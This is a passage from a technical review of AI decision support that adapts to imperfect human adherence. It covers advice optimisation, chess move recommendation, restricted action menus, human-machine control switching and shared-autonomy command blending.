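Below one half, the assistant should recommend going left at the first choice. The person was going to do that anyway, so they earn 0.5 whether they listen or not. Dieckow and Murena call advice *task-optimal* if it is best for someone who always follows it. *Person-optimal* advice (they write "user-optimal") is best for this particular person, given how often they follow advice and what they habitually do otherwise.

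The harm arises because the person decides separately at each step whether to follow the advice. If they accepted or refused both recommendations together, the expected value of task-optimal advice would be p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0.5, which is never below 0.5. An assistant could avoid the problem here by asking the person to accept or refuse the whole plan at once. But the person could then no longer change their mind halfway, and that freedom is part of what makes advice less controlling than automation.

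### Finding the best advice for a given person

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, solve the general problem. They assume that the assistant knows the person's usual policy, such as the current standard of care in a hospital. The policy that the person actually carries out is then a mixture:

π_actual = p · π_advised + (1 − p) · π_habit

The assistant controls only π_advised. To find the best one, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet turn the problem into an ordinary decision problem in which the available actions are recommendations. Recommending action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability

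P′(s′ | s, a) = p · P(s′ | s, a) + (1 − p) · Σ π_habit(b | s) · P(s′ | s, b)

where the sum covers every action b that the person might take out of habit. The rewards are mixed in the same way. The chance of a refusal is now part of the environment, much like the chance of rain, and standard planning methods apply without any change.

At the second choice in the two-choice task with p = 0.25, for example, recommending right is worth 0.25 and recommending left is worth −0.25, so the assistant would recommend right. At the first choice, recommending right is worth 0.25 · 0.25 + 0.75 · 0.5 = 0.4375 and recommending left is worth 0.5, so it recommends left.

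Advice chosen this way can't leave the person worse off on average than their habits would, because the assistant can always recommend what the person would do anyway. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also prove that the value of the best advice never falls as adherence rises, and they conclude that trying to increase compliance is always beneficial. This holds in their model because the assistant is maximising the right reward. If the assistant has misjudged what the person wants, raising compliance would weaken the protection that refusals give.

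The guarantee also requires the assistant to know p. If it knows only that p lies in some range, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that planning for the lowest value in the range gives the best worst case, but this can miss a large benefit. In the two-choice task, an assistant that plans for p = 0.25 when p is actually 0.8 recommends left, and the person earns 0.5 instead of 0.74. Planning for 0.8 when p is actually 0.25 causes a smaller loss, with the person earning 0.4375 instead of 0.5, but unlike the first mistake, it leaves them worse off than with no assistant.

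### Rare refusals can do unlimited damage

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet construct a task where advice needs this adjustment even though people follow it 99% of the time. Imagine a doctor who always prescribes an established treatment, after which the patient is well and each later period is worth 1. A new treatment gives a one-off benefit of 0.1 and leads to the same good state if the doctor handles the next step correctly. But the doctor isn't used to the new treatment, and their habit at that step leads to a permanent bad state worth −1 per period. The habit does no harm unless they prescribe the new treatment.

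If a doctor always follows the recommendations, recommending the new treatment is slightly better. The table applies the formula to a doctor who follows each recommendation 99% of the time. A higher discount factor gives more weight to later rewards.

| Discount factor | Habit alone | Advice always followed | Advice followed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 8.10 | 8.19 | 8.03 |
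| 0.99 | 98.01 | 98.11 | 96.17 |
| 0.999 | 998.0 | 998.1 | 978.3 |

The possible gain never exceeds 0.1, while the loss grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence strictly between 0 and 1, there are tasks in which task-optimal advice does worse than habit by an arbitrarily large amount. Their result concerns absolute loss. As a share of what the doctor achieves by habit, the loss in this example approaches 2p(1 − p), about 2% at 99% adherence and 50% at 50%.

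A small change to the example makes partial adherence beneficial. If the doctor's habit at the unfamiliar step leads to a better state than the recommended action does, mixing advice and habit can work better than following either alone. This is possible only if neither the algorithm nor the doctor already has the best policy.

In two simulated tasks that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet took from earlier research, the losses were smaller and depended heavily on the person's habits. The first task is to decide when to repair a machine that wears out. If the operator's habit is never to repair it, task-optimal advice is also person-optimal when adherence is at least 0.88, but below that it can fall 13% short of the best advice. If the operator's habit is to repair the machine only after it breaks down, the shortfall is at most 4%. The second task is to choose drug doses for a patient whose health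 varies. The ideal is a low dose in the two mildest conditions and a high dose in the three more severe ones.

| Doctor's habit | Task-optimal advice is best if adherence is at least | Largest shortfall below that |
|---|---|---|
| Always a low dose | 0.82 | 6.5% |
| Always a medium dose | 0.51 | 1.0% |
| Always a high dose | 0.20 | close to 0% |

So the same advice, followed equally often, can be fine for one doctor and poor for another. Adherence in practice may well be low enough for this to matter. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool 71% of the time.

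An assistant can sometimes ignore adherence. If the person's choices don't affect which situation comes next, as with a series of unrelated patients, refusals reduce the benefit of the advice but don't change which advice is best, so researchers who study single decisions can easily miss the problem. The assistant can also ignore adherence in any state from which the person's habits already achieve the best possible result, because it can recommend what the person would do anyway.

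### Learning how often a person listens

Dieckow and Murena's assistant starts without knowing how often the person will follow its advice or what they do otherwise. It keeps a set of beliefs about both. At each step it draws several possible people from these beliefs, works out the person-optimal advice for each, and makes a suggestion in proportion to how many of them it would suit. It then watches what the person does. The probability of seeing action a after suggesting a′ is

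p · [1 if a = a′, otherwise 0] + (1 − p) · π_habit(a | s)

Suppose the assistant thinks p, the probability that the person follows its advice, is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. When the person doesn't follow the advice, they choose between left and right at random. The assistant suggests right. If the person goes right, the probability that p = 0.8 rises only to 60%, because they might have gone right anyway. If they go left, it falls to 20%. If the assistant knows that the person always goes right in this situation out of habit, suggesting right is safe, but the assistant learns nothing about p when they do so.

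Dieckow and Murena tested their approach on simulated people walking across a grid to a target, with landmarks that attracted or repelled them. When the assistant was given the person's habits and adherence, person-optimal advice produced higher and steadier rewards than task-optimal advice, particularly at low adherence. Performance dropped most when the assistant greatly overestimated adherence. The version that had to learn about the person did significantly better than task-optimal advice when adherence was 0.3 or less on a map designed with strongly repelling zones, and it matched a version given full information from the start. With people who moved at random, it did about as well as task-optimal advice.

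In the last test, simulated people listened less and less, and the assistant could choose to suggest nothing. It learned to save its suggestions for the critical moments. This seems a sensible way to treat people who get tired of being advised, but Dieckow and Murena tested their approach only in a toy world, without real people.

A single probability is also a crude description of how people respond. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend their method to adherence that varies with the situation and the recommended action. A doctor may be more reluctant to follow an algorithm when the patient is critically ill, and people may accept a small change of dose more readily than a large one. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet expect that planning for trust that changes in response to the advice itself would be intractable in complex tasks.

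Other models don't assume that people either follow the advice or return to their habits. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) allows any response, assigning a probability to each action the person might take given the recommendation and the context. For example, a driver whose car suggests a certain acceleration may choose a gentler one. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), which is about design tasks, makes acceptance depend partly on whether the person can judge a proposal and wants to make the effort, so a good proposal may fail because it is too hard to evaluate. In *When not to help* (2025), the assistant decides only whether to give advice. Its advice is always correct, but people may ignore it.

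Even people who accept better advice more often, like those De Peuter and Kaski simulated, may accept good advice and then fail to follow it up. To refuse a step that is too ambitious, they have to predict their own later mistakes.

### Choosing chess moves for the player who has to continue

Chess is useful for testing these ideas because strong programs can estimate the best move and millions of recorded games show what people do next. The best move may be a sacrifice that wins only if the player finds the next five moves, while a modest move that wins a pawn gives a beginner a better chance.

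Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, choose moves with this in mind. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, rates a move by its value if the player continues perfectly. Narayanan and colleagues instead use the move's value if this player continues in their usual way:

Q_person(s, a) = immediate reward + expected V_person(s′)

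Here V_person(s′) is the player's expected result from the next position s′, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The assistant recommends the move with the highest Q_person. The benefit of stepping in is Q_person(s, a) − V_person(s), or how much the recommended move improves on letting the player choose. If the assistant can step in only once per game, that move is the best recommendation, and the best time to make it is when the benefit is largest. In practice, the rest of the game hasn't been played yet, so the assistant has to estimate whether a later position will offer a larger benefit.

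To estimate these values, Narayanan and colleagues trained a neural network on 256 million positions from games on the website Lichess. Given a position and a player's rating, a measure of playing strength, the network predicts the player's next move and the likely result of the game. It covers ratings from 400 (a beginner) to 2800.

The first test evaluated single moves in simulation, using 100,000 random positions at each of five ratings between 800 and 2400. The network played out each game 64 times after a move chosen by the original player, Stockfish or the new rule. The new rule won most often at every rating. Its advantage over Stockfish was a little over 2% for players rated 800 and about 0.3% for players rated 2400, who make fewer mistakes for the rule to take into account. This test favours the new rule because the network that simulated the players also supplied the values the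 rule used to choose moves.

The next simulations let the assistant step in repeatedly. For players rated 800, the new rule did better than Stockfish even when the assistant replaced up to half of their moves. For players rated 2400, it did better only up to about 5% of moves, and Stockfish did better beyond that. The new rule assumes that the player will choose all the later moves, which becomes less true as the assistant makes more of them. A player who gets help at every move should get the best move each time. So an assistant should adapt more to a person's weaknesses when it leaves more of the task to them.

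Narayanan and colleagues then recruited 20 players from local chess clubs to play 600 games. Each player started from 30 positions, ten for each way of choosing the move, and finished the games against a program that imitated players of about their own strength. Among players rated below 2000, the new rule led to significantly more wins than either Stockfish's moves or typical human moves. At the lowest ratings, the differences were over 35 percentage points. For the strongest players, the study detected no difference between the new rule and Stockfish.

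These differences are much larger than one should expect in ordinary games. Narayanan and colleagues chose positions where their network predicted that the new rule would beat both alternatives by at least 20 points, because random positions might have required tens of thousands of games. The results support the network's predictions for weaker players. But the network also predicted a gap of over 20 points for the strongest players, so it seems to underestimate how well they can follow up a difficult move.

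Participants in the study also had no chance to refuse the recommended move, because they first saw the board after it had been played and continued from there. The study therefore tested taking over a single step rather than giving advice. It shows that weaker players do better from positions chosen for them, but not whether they would have agreed to the move. A beginner might accept a modest move more readily than a sacrifice, which would make the rule even more useful, but might also reject both.

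### Short tips in a virtual kitchen

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, gave people advice they could ignore. Participants managed a virtual kitchen and had to finish four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Each burger needed chopping, cooking and plating, in that order. The chef was fast at chopping and cooking but slow at plating, the server was the opposite, and the sous-chef was average at everything. Participants had to decide when to give a worker a slow task and when to leave that worker idle until a better one came up.

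Each tip was a single rule that stayed on the screen, such as "Chef should never plate". The researchers recorded 355 people playing without tips, then used an algorithm to find the rule that would have added the most value if those players had followed it. New participants saw this tip, no tip, a tip that the earlier players had voted for, or a tip from a simpler algorithm designed to copy the best policy without accounting for which actions mattered most.

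In the ordinary kitchen, 1,317 people played three rounds. In the last round, 35% of those given the algorithm's tip reached the best possible result of 20 steps, compared with 24–29% in the other groups. Another 1,011 people played a harder version, in which the chef left after two rounds and they had to play four more without one. The best strategy then contradicted what they had just learned, because the slow server had to do some of the cooking.

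| Source of the tip | Tip after the chef left | Players with the best possible result in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | "Server should cook twice" | 19% |
| Earlier players | "Server should cook once" | under 1% |
| Simpler algorithm | "Sous-chef should plate twice" | under 1% |
| No tip | None | under 1% |

People without a tip needed four rounds to play as well as those with the algorithm's tip did in their first round after the chef left. People given the simpler algorithm's tip did worse than those given no tip, even though the tip was a correct part of the best strategy. Bastani and colleagues think it misled players by drawing their attention to the end of the game, when it was too late to improve much, and away from the cooking, which was the bottleneck.

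Many players ignored the algorithm's tip at first because the server was so slow at cooking, and one wrote afterwards that the tip had "seemed counter intuitive". The share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds. Players also picked up parts of the best strategy that nobody had told them about, such as having the server chop once, which the researchers measured by comparing how often each group followed rules it had never seen. Only the group given the algorithm's tip moved towards the whole of the best strategy, which suggests that they combined the tip with their own experience.

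This partly conflicts with the reasoning behind the chess study. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm rated each action by its value assuming perfect play afterwards, and Narayanan and colleagues criticise the method for this. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, the journal version of the kitchen study, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025) acknowledge that following a good tip can hurt a player who then makes poor decisions. The tip worked anyway, probably because players changed how they continued. This was easier in the kitchen, which had no random events and let players retry the same problem within minutes, than it would be for a chess player, who gets only one attempt at an unfamiliar position.

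### Does advice fitted to a weakness make it permanent?

An assistant that keeps people away from situations they handle badly may also keep them from learning to handle those situations. In the two-choice task, the assistant should advise "left" at the first choice if the person follows advice a quarter of the time. The person then earns 0.5 every time but never sees the second choice, so they can't find out that "right" is the better option there.

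Suppose the assistant recommends right instead. While the person still guesses at the second choice, they average 0.0625 less per attempt than with the safe option. Once they have learned to go right there, the same advice yields an average of 0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.5 = 0.625, which is 0.125 more than the safe option. If learning takes 20 attempts, the next ten make up for the loss, and the person comes out ahead after that. Whether the "wrong" advice is better therefore depends on how quickly the person learns and how many attempts lie ahead.

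*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off in a model where an algorithm picks which medical tests a doctor sees and the doctor interprets the results. In one example, three tests should have weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the diagnosis, but the doctor gives them 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. The doctor most overweights the first test, which is also the most informative. For a single patient, the algorithm does best to leave that test out, which gives an average squared error of 0.0925, compared with 0.2525 if the doctor uses all three.

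Now suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. If the algorithm always leaves out the first test, the error stays at 0.09 for every later patient. If it includes all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero after that, so the total error is lower from the third patient onwards. Noti and colleagues prove that the algorithm should choose more informative tests when it gives more weight to the future or when the person learns more efficiently. In an emergency, it may still be right to rely on what the doctor already understands. The proofs mostly rely on the strong assumption that the algorithm is given the truth, the doctor's beliefs and the doctor's learning speed.

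The other studies provide less evidence about entrenchment. Dieckow and Murena, like Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, treat the person's habits as fixed, so nobody in their models can learn and entrenchment does no harm. The chess study measured who won each game, not whether anyone improved, and Narayanan and colleagues leave skill development to future work. They suggest that their method could help with teaching, since it shows where players of a given strength need the most help. For players rated 800, this was often when the opponent's king was exposed, perhaps because beginners struggle to finish an attack. An assistant could steer beginners away from such attacks or make them practise.

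The kitchen experiment is the only one of these studies that followed real people over repeated attempts, and it gives the worry some support. The tip from earlier players fitted people's intuitions, and more of them followed it than followed the algorithm's tip. But people who never saw the earlier players' tip did what it recommended about as often, so it mostly recommended what people would have done anyway, and almost none of those who received it found the best strategy. This isn't a clean test, because the tip was also wrong. It said the server should cook once, but the best strategy required cooking twice. A familiar tip that was correct might have done no harm. Who controls the timing of help also seems to matter. In a chess-club experiment described by Knowledge at Wharton, students who could ask for help at any time improved by 30%, compared with 64% for those who received it only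 automatically.

In Noti and colleagues' model, whoever deploys the algorithm decides how much weight it gives to the future. Letting the person who receives the advice decide would better preserve their autonomy. Someone who wants to win tonight's game and someone who wants to be a stronger player next year need different advice in the same position, and neither can tell from a suggested move which aim it serves.

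## Limiting the person's choices or taking over some of the steps

Advice only helps if the person can tell good suggestions from bad ones, and the people judging used-car prices often couldn't. A machine can instead leave the person less to decide, either by removing some options and letting the person choose from the rest, or by carrying out some steps and leaving the others to the person. Both can improve results without anyone having to judge when the machine is right, but the person can no longer refuse everything the machine does.

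### Building a menu from scores

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested menus in a game about fighting a forest fire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, and at each step the player picks one burning tile to extinguish. The fire then spreads at random to neighbouring healthy tiles, more easily to those with many trees. A burning tile left alone burns out after three steps. The player's score is the number of tiles still healthy at the end.

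Before each choice, a neural network estimates the action value of extinguishing each burning tile, which is roughly minus the number of tiles that will still catch fire. The system rescales these estimates so that the best tile scores 1 and the worst scores 0:

score(a) = (Q(a) − lowest Q) / (highest Q − lowest Q)

A tile goes on the menu if its score is within ε (epsilon) of the best score. At ε = 0 the menu contains only the top tile, so the machine in effect decides. At ε = 1 it contains every tile. Here is a menu for five burning tiles, leaving out a small random term that the system adds to the scores:

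| Tile | Estimated value Q | Score | On the menu at ε = 0.1? | On the menu at ε = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| B | −21 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| C | −23 | 0.85 | No | Yes |
| D | −28 | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| E | −40 | 0.00 | No | No |

The rule depends on the relative differences between the estimates, not on how much is at stake. If the five estimates were −20, −20.1, −20.3, −20.8 and −22, the scores and menus would be the same. At ε = 0.1 the player would still be unable to pick tile C, even though the network's estimate for it is only about a third of a tile worse than for the best choice.

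The estimates also assume that the network makes all the later choices, so the action rated best can be bad advice for a player who will choose differently. This assumption causes fewer problems with a narrow menu, because the player's later choices are limited to tiles that the network rates highly. This may partly explain why narrow menus did best in the study.

### Searching for the best menu size

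The right ε depends on how well people choose from menus of different sizes, so Straitouri and colleagues find it by trial. The random term makes this easier by raising every score except the best by a small amount, usually less than 0.02. Tile C, which would otherwise join the menu only when ε reached 0.15, is already on it about 32% of the time at ε = 0.14. Average results therefore change gradually with ε, and games played at one value help estimate the results at nearby values.

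The search has four steps:

1. Split the range from 0 to 1 into two halves, and have people play with the value in the middle of each half (0.25 and 0.75).
2. Drop any interval whose average result is far enough below the best one.
3. Cut the remaining intervals in half and repeat, with more games at each midpoint than in the previous round.
4. When the budget of games runs out, choose the midpoint with the highest average.

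Straitouri and colleagues prove that the value their search chooses gets closer to the best one as the budget of games grows. At the settings they used, though, the proof's bound on the chance of failure is above 100%, so the evidence for the search comes from experiments. In 100 runs on results drawn from the recorded games, it came closer to the best value than a search that divided the same number of games evenly among 100 values. The search takes a lot of data. One run they show had a budget of 30,000 games, almost twice as many as people had played.

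The search produces a single ε for everyone and every situation, so a strong player gets the same menu as a weak one, and the menu is no wider when the network is unreliable. Straitouri and colleagues suggest that letting ε vary with the situation might improve results.

### Results of the wildfire game

The study's 1,600 participants each played ten games. Rewards were highest when ε was between 0.08 and 0.12. They were 29.65% higher than those of people who could choose any burning tile, and 2.31% higher than those of the network playing alone. Both differences were statistically significant. The 2.31% is probably a slight overestimate, because the researchers chose the best values of ε using the same games.

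Most of the improvement over unaided people came from the machine. The reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, so if people playing alone lost 100 tiles over several games, they would lose about 70 with the best menus, and the network alone would lose about 72. The players' choices saved roughly two of the 30 tiles. Even this small gain is notable. Choosing at random among tiles that the network rated slightly lower would probably have made things worse, so people seem to have noticed something that the network's ratings did not reflect.

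Straitouri and colleagues give a practical reason for making the limit binding. People who get ordinary advice have to learn when to rely on the machine and when to rely on themselves. A menu removes this need because it excludes the choices the machine considers worst and lets the person choose freely among the rest. Because the search covers the whole range from full human choice to none, the best menu should do at least as well on average as the person or the machine alone.

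### What a person loses when options disappear

This average can hide cases where the menu does harm. Suppose a player would have correctly picked tile C without the menu. At ε = 0.1, C appears faded on the map and the player can't select it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies this problem in single decisions, such as classifying an image. A system causes *counterfactual harm* when a person would have given the right answer alone but gives a wrong one with the system. The paper looks for menu settings that keep this harm under control. The harm could be greater in a sequential task, because the person has to continue from a worse situation. The wildfire study compared average rewards and their distributions, so its results don't show how often the menu caused this kind of harm.

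The limit is most worrying when the person knows something that the machine doesn't. Straitouri and colleagues motivate their system with the example of a doctor who has talked to the patient, while the machine has only a partial description of the case. If the doctor learns from the conversation that the third-ranked treatment is the right one, but the menu lists only two, the doctor can't choose it. The game did not test this, because the network received the same game state that the players saw.

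The players also had no goals of their own. Every healthy tile was worth one point, and the best-scoring tenth of participants received double pay. Someone planning a day trip, by contrast, may like a sight that the program ranks fortieth, and a better score doesn't make up for losing that option if the score doesn't reflect what the person wants.

The setting that produced the best score, ε = 0.1, gave the person fairly little control, because a tile was available only if it scored within the top tenth of the range. But the search did not count having a choice as a benefit, and menus beat the network at several values of ε. A designer who cared about autonomy could pick the widest menu that still performs about as well as the best one.

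### Rules that decide who acts

The other arrangement leaves the options alone and divides up the steps. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, describe a rule that decides before each step whether the person or the machine will act. It minimises the expected total of three costs:

total cost = Σ [cost of the action + cost of giving that party control + cost of switching]

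The penalty for giving a party control can represent the burden on the person. A switching penalty applies only when control switches between parties, because taking over demands extra attention. The rule for assigning control therefore has to depend on who acted last as well as the current situation.

Suppose a machine is driving towards heavy traffic, where its expected cost is 3 per row of road and the person's is 1. Having the person drive adds 0.5 per row, and each change of driver costs 2. Handing over to the person saves 1.5 per row but costs 4 for switching to the person and back, so it lowers the total cost only if the traffic lasts at least three rows. If the person is already driving, they should continue even if the traffic lasts only one row. The best driver for the same traffic can therefore depend on who was already driving.

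The rule starts with no information about how well the person or the machine drives. Where data are scarce, it assumes the most favourable behaviour consistent with them, so it keeps trying a driver until the results rule that driver out. In simulations with three lanes and obstacles, it learned to use the machine in light traffic and the person in heavy traffic. But learning this way requires letting the machine drive in heavy traffic to find out that it drives badly there. The learning runs lasted 20,000 short drives, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with a real driver. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues reduce this problem by pooling what the system learns about the road across several drivers.

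They also assume that the machine's way of driving is fixed. A machine trained to drive alone may be a poor partner, since it can steer into a lane that it would handle well but where the person will have to take over. Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, train the machine and the switching rule together. (*Triage* here means sorting decisions between people and machines.) The expected cost of letting the machine take the next step is

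C(s, machine) = c_machine + Σ π_machine(a | s) · q(s, a)

where c_machine is the charge for giving it control and q(s, a) is the expected cost of action a plus everything that follows under the switching rule. The formula for the person has the same form, and the rule usually picks the cheaper party. Because q includes later steps by both parties, the machine learns to leave the car where whoever drives next can cope. This is the same dependence that made the island a good start to the day only if the assistant stayed in control.

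In one simulation, the driver failed to notice other cars and the machine failed to notice grass. Together they did better than either alone, with the machine in control about 45% of the time. In a second, the person wanted to keep control, which the researchers represented with a penalty of 1 for every step the machine took. The machine was then in control only about 25% of the time, mainly to avoid danger, even though it recognised every obstacle. In a third, the person overlooked cars when taking over. The jointly trained system learned to keep the machine in control when a handover would be dangerous, while a system with a fixed machine handed control to the person just before reaching a car.

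These results show that a switching rule can respect a person's wish for control, but only as a penalty weighed against others. Driving onto grass carried a penalty of 2, and coming dangerously close to a car carried a penalty of 10. With a penalty of 1 for taking the wheel, the machine does so whenever it expects to avoid more than 1 in other penalties. A person who would rather risk driving onto the grass than give up the wheel needs a higher penalty for takeovers, and in these simulations the researchers chose its value.

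### Tests of switching with people

Recent experiments with people are mostly small and use quite different tasks. In *SAPS* (2026), 14 people operated a simulated robot that a pretrained model could also control. The robot succeeded in 8.3% of attempts on its own and in 44.0% when people steered it throughout. When people took over for part of the time, it succeeded in 65.5%, and participants rated the workload 16.8 points lower on a 100-point scale than when they steered throughout. So a machine that nearly always fails on its own can still save a person work if it handles the right parts of the task.

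Switching also has drawbacks that might not show up in a simulation. *Context-Aware Adaptive Shared Control for Magnetically-Driven Bimanual Dexterous Micromanipulation* (2026) compared ways for a person and a machine to handle very small objects together. Switching control between them took 19.4 seconds per task, against 21.6 seconds with a fixed division of authority, but it produced the least smooth motion, apparently because control changed so abruptly. Blending the two sets of commands avoids such jumps but doesn't always make the work easier. Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing but Not Caring*, let people steer a remote robot either by toggling between manual and automatic driving or by influencing the robot's path as it drove itself. In two studies with 20 people each, efficiency was similar and sharing control did not significantly reduce workload, though studies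 this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

A language model can also decide whose turn it is. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed a model and a person in the same maze. The team won when either reached the exit. On each turn, the model could move itself, ask the person to move in a recommended direction, or hand over the turn without a recommendation. Four of the researchers played 480 games with four models.

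Three of the models could solve such mazes almost perfectly on their own. When the person had no head start, these models made the first move themselves at least 95% of the time. When the person's route was two steps shorter, they gave the person the first move in 77.5% to 82.5% of games. The fourth model, which was much worse at mazes, showed no such pattern. The capable models involved the person when it was useful, but missed about a fifth of the clearest opportunities.

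No model began by handing over a turn without recommending a direction. The person could choose a different direction but couldn't take over a turn the model had kept. Recommendations made sense here because only the model could see the whole maze. Where the person has the better view, the same practice would bring back the risks of bad advice.

### When the person chooses the division of work

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 participants played a form of chess in which one partner names a type of piece and the other decides how to move it. On every turn, the participant chose which role to take, and an AI of intermediate strength took the other. The AI therefore either limited the participant to moves of one type of piece or chose the move after the participant had named the type.

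Participants switched roles on 405 of 1,167 moves. Some let the AI name the piece when there were too many possibilities or too little time. Others named the piece themselves to protect something valuable or, as one put it, to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in". Many felt that naming the piece gave them more control, even though the AI then made the move. Being able to limit the AI's options seems to matter to people at least as much as carrying out the action.

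A menu didn't always save effort. Some players found that it narrowed the problem, while others tried to work out why the AI had selected a particular piece for them to move. Naming the piece also took effort, because players had to predict what the AI would do with it.

Moves made just after a switch were worse, with an expected loss of position 28.8% higher than on other turns. Changing roles might itself have made play worse, but players may also have switched when they were already struggling. The researchers found no significant difference in how critical the positions were before a switch, which makes that second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The study also had no group in which a rule assigned the roles, so it doesn't show whether people divide the work better than a machine would.

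### Who controls the menu or the switch

With a menu, the person still acts at every step but has fewer options to consider, whereas switching lets them act less often but requires them to be ready to take over.

The two approaches also differ in what the person can check and when. Someone choosing from a menu compares a few options before anything happens, but can judge the excluded options only if the system shows them, as the wildfire game did with its faded tiles. When control switches to the machine, the person has no built-in chance to check its steps before they take effect, and may first learn of a mistake when control returns.

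For override, the main issue is who sets the limits:

| Arrangement | Who sets the limits | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wildfire menus | The designers, by searching for the highest average reward | Choose any tile on the menu, but no other |
| Learned switching and triage | A learned rule that uses the designers' costs | Act only on the steps it assigns to them |
| Shared maze | The language model, on every turn | Ignore the recommended direction, but not claim a turn |
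| Piece-naming chess | The person, on every turn | Change roles, but never make a whole move alone |
| Remote robot with a toggle | The person | Switch between manual and automatic driving |

A switching rule can also give the two parties unequal rights. In Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, the machine can't take control from the person without agreement, while the person can take it back without the machine's agreement. The model gives such a takeover only a probability p of happening, which stands for how alert and willing to intervene the person is. Trying to take over is worthwhile when

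p · (saving from human control) > cost of taking over

If human control would save 5 and taking over costs 2, p must be above 0.4. Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule only on a simulated drone. In their setup, the person and machine minimise the same cost, so "agreement" means that the calculation favours a handover, though a real person might disagree.

Menus could include a similar right by letting the person select an excluded option with an extra click. The person would then have to judge when the machine is wrong, which binding menus make unnecessary, and this discretion may or may not improve results on average. A binding menu is reasonable for a game with a fixed score and nothing hidden from the machine. Allowing the extra click seems worth the risk for a day trip or a patient's treatment, where the person may know something decisive that the scores leave out.

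## Blending human and machine commands

Under shared autonomy, the person and the machine steer at the same time. The person keeps pushing a joystick, and a computer combines that input with its own command up to 50 times a second. Nobody could approve each movement at that rate, so the person's control depends on how much weight the computer gives their input when the two commands disagree.

### One disagreement, three rules

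Suppose a person is steering a robot hand across a table. A cup stands ahead to the left, a bottle ahead to the right, and a tall glass straight ahead. The person wants the cup and pushes left to avoid the glass. Because their earlier pushes went slightly right, the machine starts with a 90% probability that they want the bottle.

The simplest rule is a weighted average of the two commands, which Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, write as

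executed command = α · machine's command + (1 − α) · person's command

The blending weight α ranges from 0, where the person has direct control, to 1, where the machine has full control. Many systems pick the most likely goal and raise α as they become more confident in it. One common measure of confidence is 1 − d/D, where d is the distance from the hand to the nearest target and D is a cut-off beyond which confidence is zero. With this measure, the machine gives no help until the hand is close to a target.

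In the example, the machine picks the bottle and commands a diagonal step of length 1 (0.71 right and 0.71 forward). The person commands a step of length 1 to the left. With α at one half, the hand moves 0.15 left and 0.35 forward, mostly towards the glass, which neither command alone would have hit. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) point to this as a general weakness of averaging, because two commands may each be safe but nothing checks whether their combination is.

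Their own method doesn't settle on one goal. It gives each possible goal g a probability b(g) and picks the robot action a with the lowest expected cost:

Q(b, u, a) = Σ b(g) · Q_g(x, u, a)

Here x is the hand's position, u is the person's push, and Q_g is the total remaining cost if the person wants g, so lower is better, unlike with the action values in earlier sections. The formula treats the goal as if it will become known at the next step, which makes it fast enough to run 50 times a second. It also means that the robot never moves just to see how the person reacts, whereas De Peuter and Kaski's adviser could make a suggestion partly to learn from the response.

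The person's pushes change the probabilities. A push is more likely under a goal if it brings that goal closer:

P(u | g) = exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u))

where V_g is the lowest cost of reaching g from the current position, and Q_g(x, u) is the cost if the person pushes u and the robot adds nothing. If each unit of distance costs 1, the push to the left brings the hand 0.71 closer to the cup and takes it 0.71 further from the bottle. Someone who wants the cup is therefore about 4.1 times as likely to make that push (e^1.41), and the probability of the bottle falls from 90% to 69%.

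Far from any target, the robot moves towards every goal in proportion to its probability. Here it contributes 0.26 right and 0.71 forward, because the sideways parts of its movements towards the two goals mostly cancel, while the forward part helps with both. Adding the person's push gives 0.74 left and 0.71 forward, which is almost exactly the direction of the cup. A second push to the left would make the cup the more likely goal, at 65%.

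Only the person's pushes count as evidence of what they want. If the robot's own movements counted too, moving towards the bottle would raise the estimated probability that the person wanted the bottle. Near a target, the robot reduces its assistance so that the person can make the final adjustments. In an earlier version of the method, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, also added a penalty for departing from the person's command, equal to the squared difference between the robot's command and the person's. In practice, both versions add the assistance to the person's push. The tested cost function included only distance, so if the person let go of the joystick in this example, the hand would continue towards the glass. The same formula could include a penalty for collisions.

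The third rule starts from the person's command and changes it only if it is too bad. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, have the machine estimate a value Q for every action and subtract the lowest one, giving Q′. It then executes the action most similar to the person's command among those that satisfy

Q′(a) ≥ (1 − τ) · Q′(best action)

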